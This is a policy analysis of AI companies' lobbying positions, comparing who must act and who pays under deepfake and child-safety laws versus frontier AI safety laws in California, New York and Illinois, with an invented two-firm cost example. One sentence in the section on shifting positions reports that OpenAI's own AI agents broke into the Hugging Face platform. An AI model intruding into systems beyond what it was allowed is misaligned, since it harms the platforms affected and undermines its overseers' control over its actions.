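# Why AI Companies Endorse Deepfake and Child-Safety Bills While Opposing Frontier AI Rules

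## The two kinds of AI bill and the question of motive

California legislators tried to introduce 65 bills touching on AI in the 2024 session (Tong, *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*, 2024), and AI companies backed some and fought others. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did both within a few days. On 21 August OpenAI (2024) wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, his bill to put safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. By 26 August it had written to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks to support AB 3211, her bill to make technology companies label AI-generated content.

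Large technology and AI companies later took similar pairs of positions elsewhere. They endorsed bills against sexual deepfakes and the copying of people's voices and faces, and bills on children's use of chatbots. Many of them, or associations they fund, also lobbied against safety rules for advanced models. The split was never complete, and at OpenAI it did not last. In August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law for advanced models that it had opposed as a bill (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

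### Narrow harm bills and frontier bills

A narrow harm bill targets one identifiable injury from AI. The clearest example is the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which addresses non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a person shared without that person's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the Act makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish such images, and it requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal provisions cover both authentic photographs and "digital forgeries", regardless of which AI model produced a forgery or how capable that model is.

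A frontier bill puts safety, disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers of the most capable AI models. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as expensive modifications of such models. It required developers to write a safety protocol before training began, and later to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. These duties applied even if no one had been harmed or had complained. The bill aimed to prevent catastrophes: weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that kill many people or do at least $500 million of damage, comparable destruction by a model acting with little human oversight, and "other grave harms" of similar severity.

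The two kinds of bill differ in whether they focus on harm to a victim or on the safety of a frontier model. Some bills are harder to classify. AB 3211 addressed deception about the origin of pictures and recordings, which often has no single victim. It still belongs with the narrow harm bills because it concerned labels on content and did not address the safety of the underlying model.

Chatbot safety bills are harder to classify. California's Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. According to Forlini's *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (2026), the law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of output, including self-harm content, romantic roleplay and excessive flattery. In October 2026, New York banned a dozen "unsafe AI companion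 features" in conversations with minors, the Associated Press reported in *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Such rules govern how a model behaves in ordinary conversation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group on data protection and AI governance, told the agency that New York's wording leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". California's September legislation also calls for risk assessments and independent audits, the usual tools of a frontier bill. Chatbot safety bills can therefore impose heavy duties, but they still count as narrow harm bills because the injured people are a definite group, the injuries are concrete, and the rules don't apply only to chatbots that run on especially powerful models.

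Utah's HB 286 combined the two kinds of bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them would have had to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors could reach, a child protection plan. It was therefore a frontier bill with a narrow child-safety provision attached. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate despite that provision.

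### State law, federal law and preemption

Most of these bills come from state legislatures. In California, "SB" bills begin in the Senate and "AB" bills in the Assembly; both chambers must pass a bill before the governor signs or vetoes it. Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, citing concerns about which models it covered, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted. A company that loses in the legislature can therefore still try to persuade the governor to veto the bill. The president can also veto bills from Congress, which needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override.

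Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, under the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation contains words that displace state law, from implied preemption, where the displacement follows from the structure and purpose of the federal law. An earlier edition (Congressional Research Service, 2019) divides implied preemption into cases where federal rules occupy a whole field and cases where a state rule conflicts with federal law, either because nobody can obey both or because the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do.

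For AI, the arguments are mostly about express preemption and its limits. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand. It can also contain a carve-out, an exemption for certain laws, such as those protecting children. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of June 2026, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting but leave state protections for minors in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A moratorium bars state laws for a limited time. One bipartisan House proposal would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

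Preemption connects the two kinds of bill. A developer that dislikes a state's frontier law can try to defeat it in that state or hope that Congress will preempt it, and supporting narrow harm bills can help win votes for preemption. The White House tried such a trade in June 2026, when it offered Congress support for child-safety and likeness bills in return for blocking state AI laws, as Stan reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026).

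### What counts as a company's position

An endorsement is a company's own public statement or letter supporting a named bill. On 28 August 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, which became Adam's Law, with "SUPPORT" in the subject line. Three days later, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) made the same case to the public. Sometimes a company also helps write the rule. In January 2026, OpenAI and the child-safety group Common Sense Media agreed to merge their competing proposals for a California ballot measure on chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

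Other conduct can look like endorsement without being endorsement. In its 2024 letter against SB 1047, OpenAI supported "the bill's goal" but opposed the bill. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the talks over Adam's Law, but taking part in talks doesn't show that they wanted the bill to pass. Silence is even harder to interpret, since a company may not care about a bill, may not want to anger a governor, or may be leaving the argument to others.

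That somebody is often a trade association, which is funded by member companies and lobbies in its own name. The most relevant here are TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). At a panel in December 2026, the CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued for a consistent national standard and warned that differing state rules would burden smaller businesses, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). His remarks are good evidence of the CCIA's position but weaker evidence of any one member's, because a member may disagree with the association or may be content to let it take an unpopular position that the member would not take under its own name.

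### Three explanations

One explanation for why a company would back one kind of bill and fight the other is strategic concession, in which the company supports a rule that is cheap to comply with because it expects this to make a more expensive rule less likely. On this account, OpenAI backed AB 3211 because it expected legislators, or the governor, to feel less pressure to enact SB 1047 once they had done something visible about AI.

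In cases of sincere agreement, a company supports one bill because it believes the bill addresses a real harm well, and believes the bill it opposes does not. OpenAI made this kind of argument in its letter to Wiener, saying that risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are national security matters that federal agencies have the expertise to handle, while states can usefully make targeted rules on issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Anyone who believed that would have taken the same two positions in August 2024.

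Reputational positioning means supporting a bill to win approval from the public, politicians, courts or customers, whatever the effect on other bills. In 2024 many countries held elections and deepfakes were in the news, so a company worried about its reputation would have had reason to back a labelling bill even if SB 1047 had never existed.

The three motives can coexist. A company's researchers may believe in a rule, its lobbyists may choose when to announce support, and its executives may enjoy the headlines. OpenAI's change of course in 2026 drew all three interpretations. The company had come to support some bills "after reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) accepted that preventing a catastrophe might be part of the company's purpose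 but doubted that it was all of it. Charlie Blaettler, whose political group campaigns for AI regulation, accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). A company can therefore gain from an endorsement and still be sincere, and it can write a well-argued letter for strategic reasons. To judge whether a particular motive mattered, it is useful to ask whether the company would have endorsed the bill without it.

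### Different firms, different costs

"Industry" is a misleading word in this debate because different rules burden different firms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act places the removal duty on platforms that host users' posts. For that reason, the legal commentary *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) called the technology industry's support for the law "shortsighted." That support suggests that companies don't endorse only laws that cost them nothing. SB 1047 would have fallen mainly on the few developers able to spend $100 million on training a model. Meta and Google both run platforms and build models, so they can expect costs from either kind of law. The burden also varies among developers. Forlini reported that Anthropic negotiated its way out of Adam's Law because it does not allow users under 18.

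Chip firms have other worries, chiefly limits on what they may sell to China, where their interests can conflict with those of the developers who buy from them. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, citing a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, reports that OpenAI privately told lawmakers in 2026 that it favoured tighter export controls, while the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the compliance costs of one of the bills.

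Investors often hold stakes in many companies, so a rule that spares one of those companies can still hurt them. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, told Wiener that SB 1047 would "hinder innovation and investment". Reuters found that the firm and its founders gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) that opposes restrictive AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the same group $25 million, which OpenAI says they did in a personal capacity. OpenAI, its president and one of its investors may therefore have different aims for AI law, or may only appear to.

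Positions also change over time, so a claim about what OpenAI wants from lawmakers needs a date. In August 2025, OpenAI warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety" (OpenAI, 2025). By July 2026, its global affairs chief was welcoming frontier legislation in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). In September, after its own AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acts (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

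### From 2024 to December 2026

The congressional elections of November 2026 changed who will settle these questions at the federal level. Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so bills must still get past a president who prefers light regulation, according to *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is already rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Scott Wiener, an incoming member, has plans for federal safety standards and fines for breaking them, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

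| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21–26 August 2024 | OpenAI opposes SB 1047 and backs AB 3211 | OpenAI; Tong |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Foley & Lardner |
| 19 May 2025 | President Trump signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act; platforms have a year to set up removal procedures | Congressional Research Service |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, California's frontier transparency law | Fortune |
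| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Broadband Breakfast |
| 9 January 2026 | OpenAI and Common Sense Media merge their chatbot ballot proposals | Bloomberg Government |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House proposes a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI | Broadband Breakfast |
| June 2026 | House members propose a three-year preemption of state AI laws; the White House offers its trade; the FRONTIER Act appears | Kelley; Stan; Crowell & Moring |
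| August 2026 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 and endorses SB 1119 | Constantin; O'Leary |
| 9–10 September 2026 | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules; Newsom signs two bills on independent AI audits, then Adam's Law | The Star; Forlini |
| 28 October 2026 | New York's governor signs the ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors | Associated Press |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of the next Congress | Lau and colleagues |
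| 19 November 2026 | Trahan publishes an outline that would let stricter state laws stand | Broadband Breakfast |
| 1 December 2026 | The CCIA's chief executive argues for one national standard; Utah's Doug Fiefia plans to bring his frontier bill back | Keith |

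## Who must act and who pays under deepfake laws and frontier bills

The TAKE IT DOWN Act can cover a company that no frontier law covers, and vice versa. A company's legal exposure depends on whom a law binds, what event triggers the duty, and who can bring a case if the company fails to comply. These details also determine how much a company gives up by endorsing a bill, which is very little if the duties fall on others.

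### Publishing and hosting under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act contains a criminal ban on publishing intimate images and a removal rule for platforms, which the Congressional Research Service describes separately. The two provisions apply to different defendants, and different officials enforce them.

The criminal part of the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies to anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image through an online service. If the image is synthetic and shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to its publication and had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in public or commercially. They must also prove that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The Act defines a "digital forgery" as an image that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. For images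 of minors, the test is whether the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor.

Each of these offences requires publication or a threat to publish. Someone who makes a forgery and shows it to nobody commits no crime under the Act, and the Act creates no offence for the company whose model produced the image. This is a little surprising because, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the case behind the law began in October 2023, when classmates of two high school students used "nudify" tools to turn the students' social media photos into fake explicit images. Congress responded with rules for the people who spread such images and the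 sites that host them.

The platform part applies to websites and apps that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for users' content, and to any service that regularly publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate imagery as part of its business. It exempts broadband providers, email, and sites whose operators choose most of the content. It therefore seems not to cover a company that only sells access to a model and gives users no place to post what they make.

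A covered platform must act once the person in the image, or an authorised representative, sends a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Act does not require it to look for images that nobody has reported.

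The Act also makes it easy to decide whether to remove an image. A platform that removes one in good faith is immune from claims over the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and the Act gives the person who posted it no procedure for getting it restored. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship" partly for reasons like these. This also saves platforms money, because reviewers who remove anything plausible spend less time on each request and expose the company to less risk than reviewers who investigate.

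The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has enforced the removal duty since 19 May 2026. The Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores them, but they can report it to the FTC. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) says the agency may seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. Nobody yet knows how large the total could be. *Covered platforms, are you ready to Take It Down*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, says the total depends on how the agency counts violations and could be "staggering" for a large platform if each viewing of an image counted as one.

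Shortly before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 companies about their obligations. The recipients included Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* also encouraged platforms to share hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images, with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and StopNCII.org so that other sites could block the same files. The Act does not require platforms to share hashes.

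### Replicas, hosts and tools under NO FAKES

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal property right in a person's voice and visual likeness. It covers digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a real person, whether or not they are sexual. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it includes a private right of action, so the person imitated or a record company with an exclusive contract for a recording artist's services could sue.

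The sponsors have not always described the liability accurately. In 2025, Senator Amy Klobuchar's office said the bill would hold companies liable "if they produce an unauthorized digital replica". But the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025) and *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) both attach liability to displaying, distributing or otherwise making a replica available to the public, so producing one in private is not enough. An AI company would not be liable merely because its model generated a singer's voice for a customer who then uploaded the song elsewhere.

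A platform that hosts the song would be liable only after it had received a valid notice or a court order, or had deliberately avoided receiving one. It could then keep its safe harbour, which protects it from liability, by removing the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible and telling both the complainant and the uploader. Sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the replica's digital fingerprint. The bill sets no 48-hour limit and, apart from that matching duty, imposes no general obligation to monitor.

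In both versions, damages would depend on whether the platform made a good-faith effort to follow the procedures. A platform that did would owe $25,000 per work, while one that did not would owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work. If the victim's actual damages plus the profits from the replica came to more, the platform would owe that sum instead. Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations.

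Platforms would also lose a legal defence under NO FAKES. Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover intellectual property claims, and the bill classifies itself as an intellectual property law for that purpose. Platforms would have to rely on the bill's own safe harbours instead. A company such as YouTube that endorses the bill is therefore accepting greater legal exposure, even if it already removes replicas on request.

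Toolmakers face a separate test. The bill would make a company liable for offering a product or service that meets any one of three conditions:

- its primary design purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of a "specifically identified" person or people;
- it has only limited commercial use apart from producing them;
- the company, or someone working with its knowledge, markets it for producing them.

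An app advertised as a way to sing in a particular star's voice without permission would probably meet the third condition. A general-purpose model that can imitate the same star but has thousands of other uses would meet none of the three. It is less clear whether an app that clones any voice a customer uploads would meet one, because the customer, not the company, picks the person. The bill provides an explicit safe harbour for products that meet none of the conditions, so a company that distributes one isn't directly or secondarily liable for the replicas that people later publish with it.

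Most of the changes in the 2026 bill reduce liability. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies the new counter-notice procedure as the most significant. A user who objects to a removal can file a statement signed before a notary and under penalty of perjury. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days unless the complainant sues. The bill also adds exemptions for libraries, archives and educational institutions, and the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) lists technical fixes for music streaming services.

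A less conspicuous addition to the 2025 text could matter more to AI developers. Under the 2026 text, a company that is not an "online service" escapes liability if it acts to remove or disable access to the offending material as soon as feasible after learning of it. The committee's version then added protection for replicas that resemble a real person purely by coincidence, provided the person is not publicly known or has no commercially valuable likeness.

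The preemption clause is narrower than the phrase "national standard" suggests. It would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films. It would preserve claims that already existed on 2 January 2025, including those against toolmakers, and state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever their date. In practice, it would mostly stop states from creating new likeness claims. It would not affect SB 53 or the other frontier laws, so a company that wanted to override them would need a different bill.

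### What the frontier bills require

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed the heaviest duties of the four on developers. Its final text required them to have a safety protocol, undergo a yearly audit, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and be able to shut a model down completely. They also had to take reasonable care to prevent the catastrophic harms that the bill listed, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation.

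California's SB 53, enacted a year later, leaves out the release restriction, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audit. Large developers must instead publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the thresholds as 10^26 computing operations, counting fine-tuning, and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers have 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

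Amendments to New York's RAISE Act after the legislature passed it brought it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the final amendment replaced a test based on computing costs with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

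Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes two ways the New York law departs from SB 53: it sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write rules. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* explains that the office will share enforcement with the attorney general and can accept federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting. The office could add detail to companies' duties after the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which makes the eventual cost harder to predict than if it depended on the penalties alone.

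Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. The law requires frameworks and transparency reports much like California's, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, but adds a yearly independent third-party audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York had an equivalent. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts trusting developers' own documents with having outsiders check them. An auditor can find that a company broke a promise in its published framework, which makes such promises riskier to make.

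Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Developers must also send that agency regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns and requires confidential channels for doing so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date for the disclosure and whistleblower duties and January 2028 for the framework and audit duties.

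The same firm considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard. A developer that has written a framework for one law can reuse most of it for the other two, which lowers the cost of complying. The similarity also weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, at least for these three laws, although reporting deadlines still differ and only Illinois requires the audit.

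| Law or bill | Who must act | What starts the duty | What they must do | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act: crime | Anyone who publishes intimate images | Knowing publication or a threat | Not publish without consent | Federal prosecutors | 2 years in prison, or 3 if the victim is a minor, plus a fine |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act: platforms | Sites and apps for users' content | A valid request | Remove within 48 hours, with known identical copies | FTC | $53,088 per violation |
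| NO FAKES (2026 bill): hosts | Online services | Notice or a court order | Remove as soon as feasible; upload sites also remove matching copies | Right holders, in court | $750,000 per work, or actual damages plus profits if higher; punitive damages possible |
| NO FAKES (2026 bill): toolmakers | Firms offering tools for unauthorised replicas | Knowledge; for most online services, notice | Stop offering the tool | Right holders, in court | $25,000 per product, or $750,000 for an online service that made no good-faith effort; higher damages possible |
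| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Start of training | Protocol, shutdown capability, reasonable care, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours | California attorney general | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developing or releasing a covered model | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days or 24 hours | California attorney general | $1 million per violation |
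| RAISE Act | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developing or releasing a covered model | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours | New York attorney general and a state financial services office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developing or releasing a covered model | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audit from 2028 | Illinois attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |

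### What two invented firms would pay

Two invented companies, Duo and Solo, illustrate how legal duties create costs for the companies that must carry them out. The costs are also invented and don't estimate what any real company pays. Duo runs a large video platform and develops a frontier model. Solo develops a frontier model and sells access to it, but has no platform. Each earns more than $500 million a year and spent $200 million on computing power for its latest model.

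Duo already has a removal system for copyright complaints and for posts that break its own rules. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask it to take down intimate images, and it already handles 90,000 of those requests within 48 hours. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires Duo to speed up the other 10,000, which costs $20 each, or $200,000. Duo also spends $1.5 million on more weekend staff and $300,000 on a new request form and legal advice. Its total is $2 million a year. A rival platform without a removal system would have the same expenses, plus $10 million a year to build the necessary part of one, for a total of $12 million. Solo pays nothing because it hosts no posts.

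If NO FAKES became law, Duo would receive perhaps 50,000 more notices. Each would cost $40 to handle because reviewers have to consider whether the replica is parody or news. Counter-notices and lawyers would add $1 million, bringing the total to $3 million. Solo would spend $200,000 on advice about why its general-purpose model falls outside the test for tools. Together, the two narrow laws would cost Duo $5 million a year and Solo $200,000.

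The frontier laws cost the two firms the same amount. For SB 53, each needs 15 people to write the framework, assess risks and prepare the reports, which comes to $6 million a year at $400,000 per person. New York's faster reporting requirement adds $0.5 million. Illinois adds $3 million for an auditor and $2 million for five people to work with the auditor. Each firm pays $11.5 million a year for the three state laws, a little over twice what Duo pays for the narrow laws and more than 57 times what Solo pays.

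Solo therefore has the most to gain from a strategic concession, because it can endorse both narrow laws at almost no cost to itself while its competitor bears most of the cost. Complying with them would cost Duo something, but less than it would cost a platform without a removal system, so Duo may gain an advantage over smaller rivals.

These conclusions depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that the firms have no existing safety programme. If both had voluntarily published safety frameworks before SB 53 passed, the law might add only $1 million to their costs instead of $6 million, and the three state laws together would cost $6.5 million. Like a platform with a removal system, a developer with a safety programme already does most of the work the law requires, and the law may impose the same work on competitors that don't. A well-prepared developer therefore has a financial reason to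 support a transparency law, and cost alone cannot explain opposition to every frontier bill.

The other assumption concerns delay. SB 1047 would have cost each firm about $11 million a year for the same staff and the same audit, roughly as much as the three later laws combined. But suppose the duty to withhold a dangerous model delayed a release by two months, and the model would have earned $50 million a month. The firm would then postpone $100 million of revenue, more than any other figure in the example, and might lose some of it to a competitor. Whether the delay would happen depends on how dangerous the model is and how strictly a court would read "reasonable care", and companies and legislators could honestly disagree about both.

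Penalties, however, could be higher under the narrow laws than under the frontier bills. If Duo ignored 1,000 valid requests and the FTC counted each as one violation, it could face penalties of about $53 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused serious harm could have cost either firm up to $20 million. A company confident in its removal system will care mainly about the low cost of complying with the narrow laws, even though violations could be very expensive for a platform.

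### Narrow laws that reach toolmakers

The pattern of who pays would be stronger evidence of AI companies' motives if they supported narrow laws only when the duties fell on users and hosts. Laws against "nudification" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, are a useful test because they target the maker of the tool.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act reaches nudify services only indirectly. In May 2026, the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies offering nudify tools that they appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of images from their sites. The FTC's *TIDA Nudify Warning Letter Template* adds that the warning was not a formal finding of a violation. The agency's approach treats a nudify site as a platform. On that reading, a company could satisfy the removal rule by adding a request form and deleting reported images while still selling the tool, though other laws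 may forbid the business.

NO FAKES comes closer, but its test for tools refers to specifically identified people, while a nudify service usually works on any photograph a customer supplies. A service that advertised fake nudes of a named actress would be easier to sue than one that let customers choose whom to depict.

States have targeted deepfake services more directly. California's AB 621, which Newsom signed in October 2025, allows victims and public prosecutors to sue people who run deepfake pornography services and companies that knowingly keep those services running. For a cloud host or payment company, the duty resembles notice and takedown, except that the company may have to drop a customer rather than remove a post. NO FAKES would probably leave AB 621 in force, because its preemption clause exempts state statutes on sexually explicit replicas. A 2025 Minnesota bill proposed penalties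 for websites and apps that make nudification available to people in the state.

The European Union's AI Act now includes a ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate imagery, which applies from 2 December 2026. A removal system does little to help a company comply, because the violation occurs before anyone complains. The cost to a general-purpose developer depends on whether regulators apply the ban only to services built for nudification or also to image models with weak safeguards. If the ban covers those models, the developer would have to test and restrict the model itself, which is much closer to what a frontier law requires.

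The companies' record on NO FAKES fits the cost explanation without proving it. OpenAI, IBM and YouTube all endorsed the 2026 bill, including its liability for toolmakers, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. OpenAI makes tools that can imitate people, so developers do not reject every narrow rule aimed at toolmakers. But the bill's test for toolmaker liability protects general-purpose models, and the 2026 text lets many other companies avoid liability by acting once they learn of a problem. Someone who sincerely wanted to punish abusive apps without banning ordinary software might well draft the bill the same way. Support for a rule that made developers liable for what their general-purpose image models produce would be better evidence of sincere agreement, because such a rule would cost them more.

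## What theories of corporate political strategy predict

Companies in other industries have also endorsed laws that they would have to obey. In June 2009, the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions nationwide and let companies trade permits to emit. According to Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy*, the bill followed a draft from the US Climate Action Partnership, whose members included BP, Duke Energy and Caterpillar. The aluminium producer Alcoa, a founding member, was one of the bill's most vocal supporters, even though energy makes up about a fifth of the cost of producing aluminium.

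Economists and political scientists give several reasons why a company might support regulation. The rule may hurt its rivals more, the company may hope to avoid something stricter, or it may expect some law to pass anyway. Most of the research concerns environmental policy, so it can show which motives are plausible for AI companies and what evidence to expect from each, but it can't establish any particular company's motive.

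### Gaining from a rule that hurts rivals more

A company can profit by raising its competitors' costs, a strategy that Salop and Scheffman described in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Selling at a loss to drive rivals out requires large reserves and pays off only if they leave. By contrast, rivals with higher costs tend to cut output and raise prices right away, so the company can benefit even if they all stay in business. Regulation can have the same effect if it costs rivals more than it costs its supporters, as app makers might hope when they back age checks run by app stores.

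Kennard turns this idea into a model of lobbying. Two firms sell the same product, and each offers campaign contributions to a policymaker, who weighs the money against their own view of the right level of regulation, *r*. Regulation adds *r*/*F* to a firm's cost of producing each unit. *F* is the firm's "green capital", meaning anything that makes it cheaper for the firm to adjust, such as newer machinery or a supply of clean electricity. Once the firms have chosen how much to produce, firm 1's profit before contributions is:

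π₁ = (α + rγ₁)² / 9, where γ₁ = 1/F₂ − 2/F₁

Here α measures the size of the market. Firm 1's profit rises with regulation only if γ₁ is positive, which requires firm 1 to have more than twice as much green capital as firm 2. With a smaller advantage, the customers firm 1 wins from firm 2 don't make up for the increase in its own costs.

Suppose α is 10 and firm 2's green capital is 1. Without regulation, each firm earns about 11.1. If the policymaker sets *r* at 2 and firm 1's green capital is 4, firm 1's profit rises to 13.4 while firm 2's falls to 4.7. But if firm 1's green capital is only 1.5, both firms earn less than they would without regulation, with firm 1 earning 9.7 and firm 2 earning 6.0. Firm 1 would then lobby against the regulation, even though adjusting costs it less than it costs firm 2.

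A company is less likely to support a regulation that some of its competitors escape. In Kennard's extension to international trade, a firm needs a threefold advantage to support the law, rather than a twofold one, when one foreign firm that the law doesn't reach is added. An exempt domestic rival would have the same effect. A company that supports a law because it burdens competitors should therefore object to exemptions for them. It may also lose interest if the government helps those competitors comply, since its advantage would shrink.

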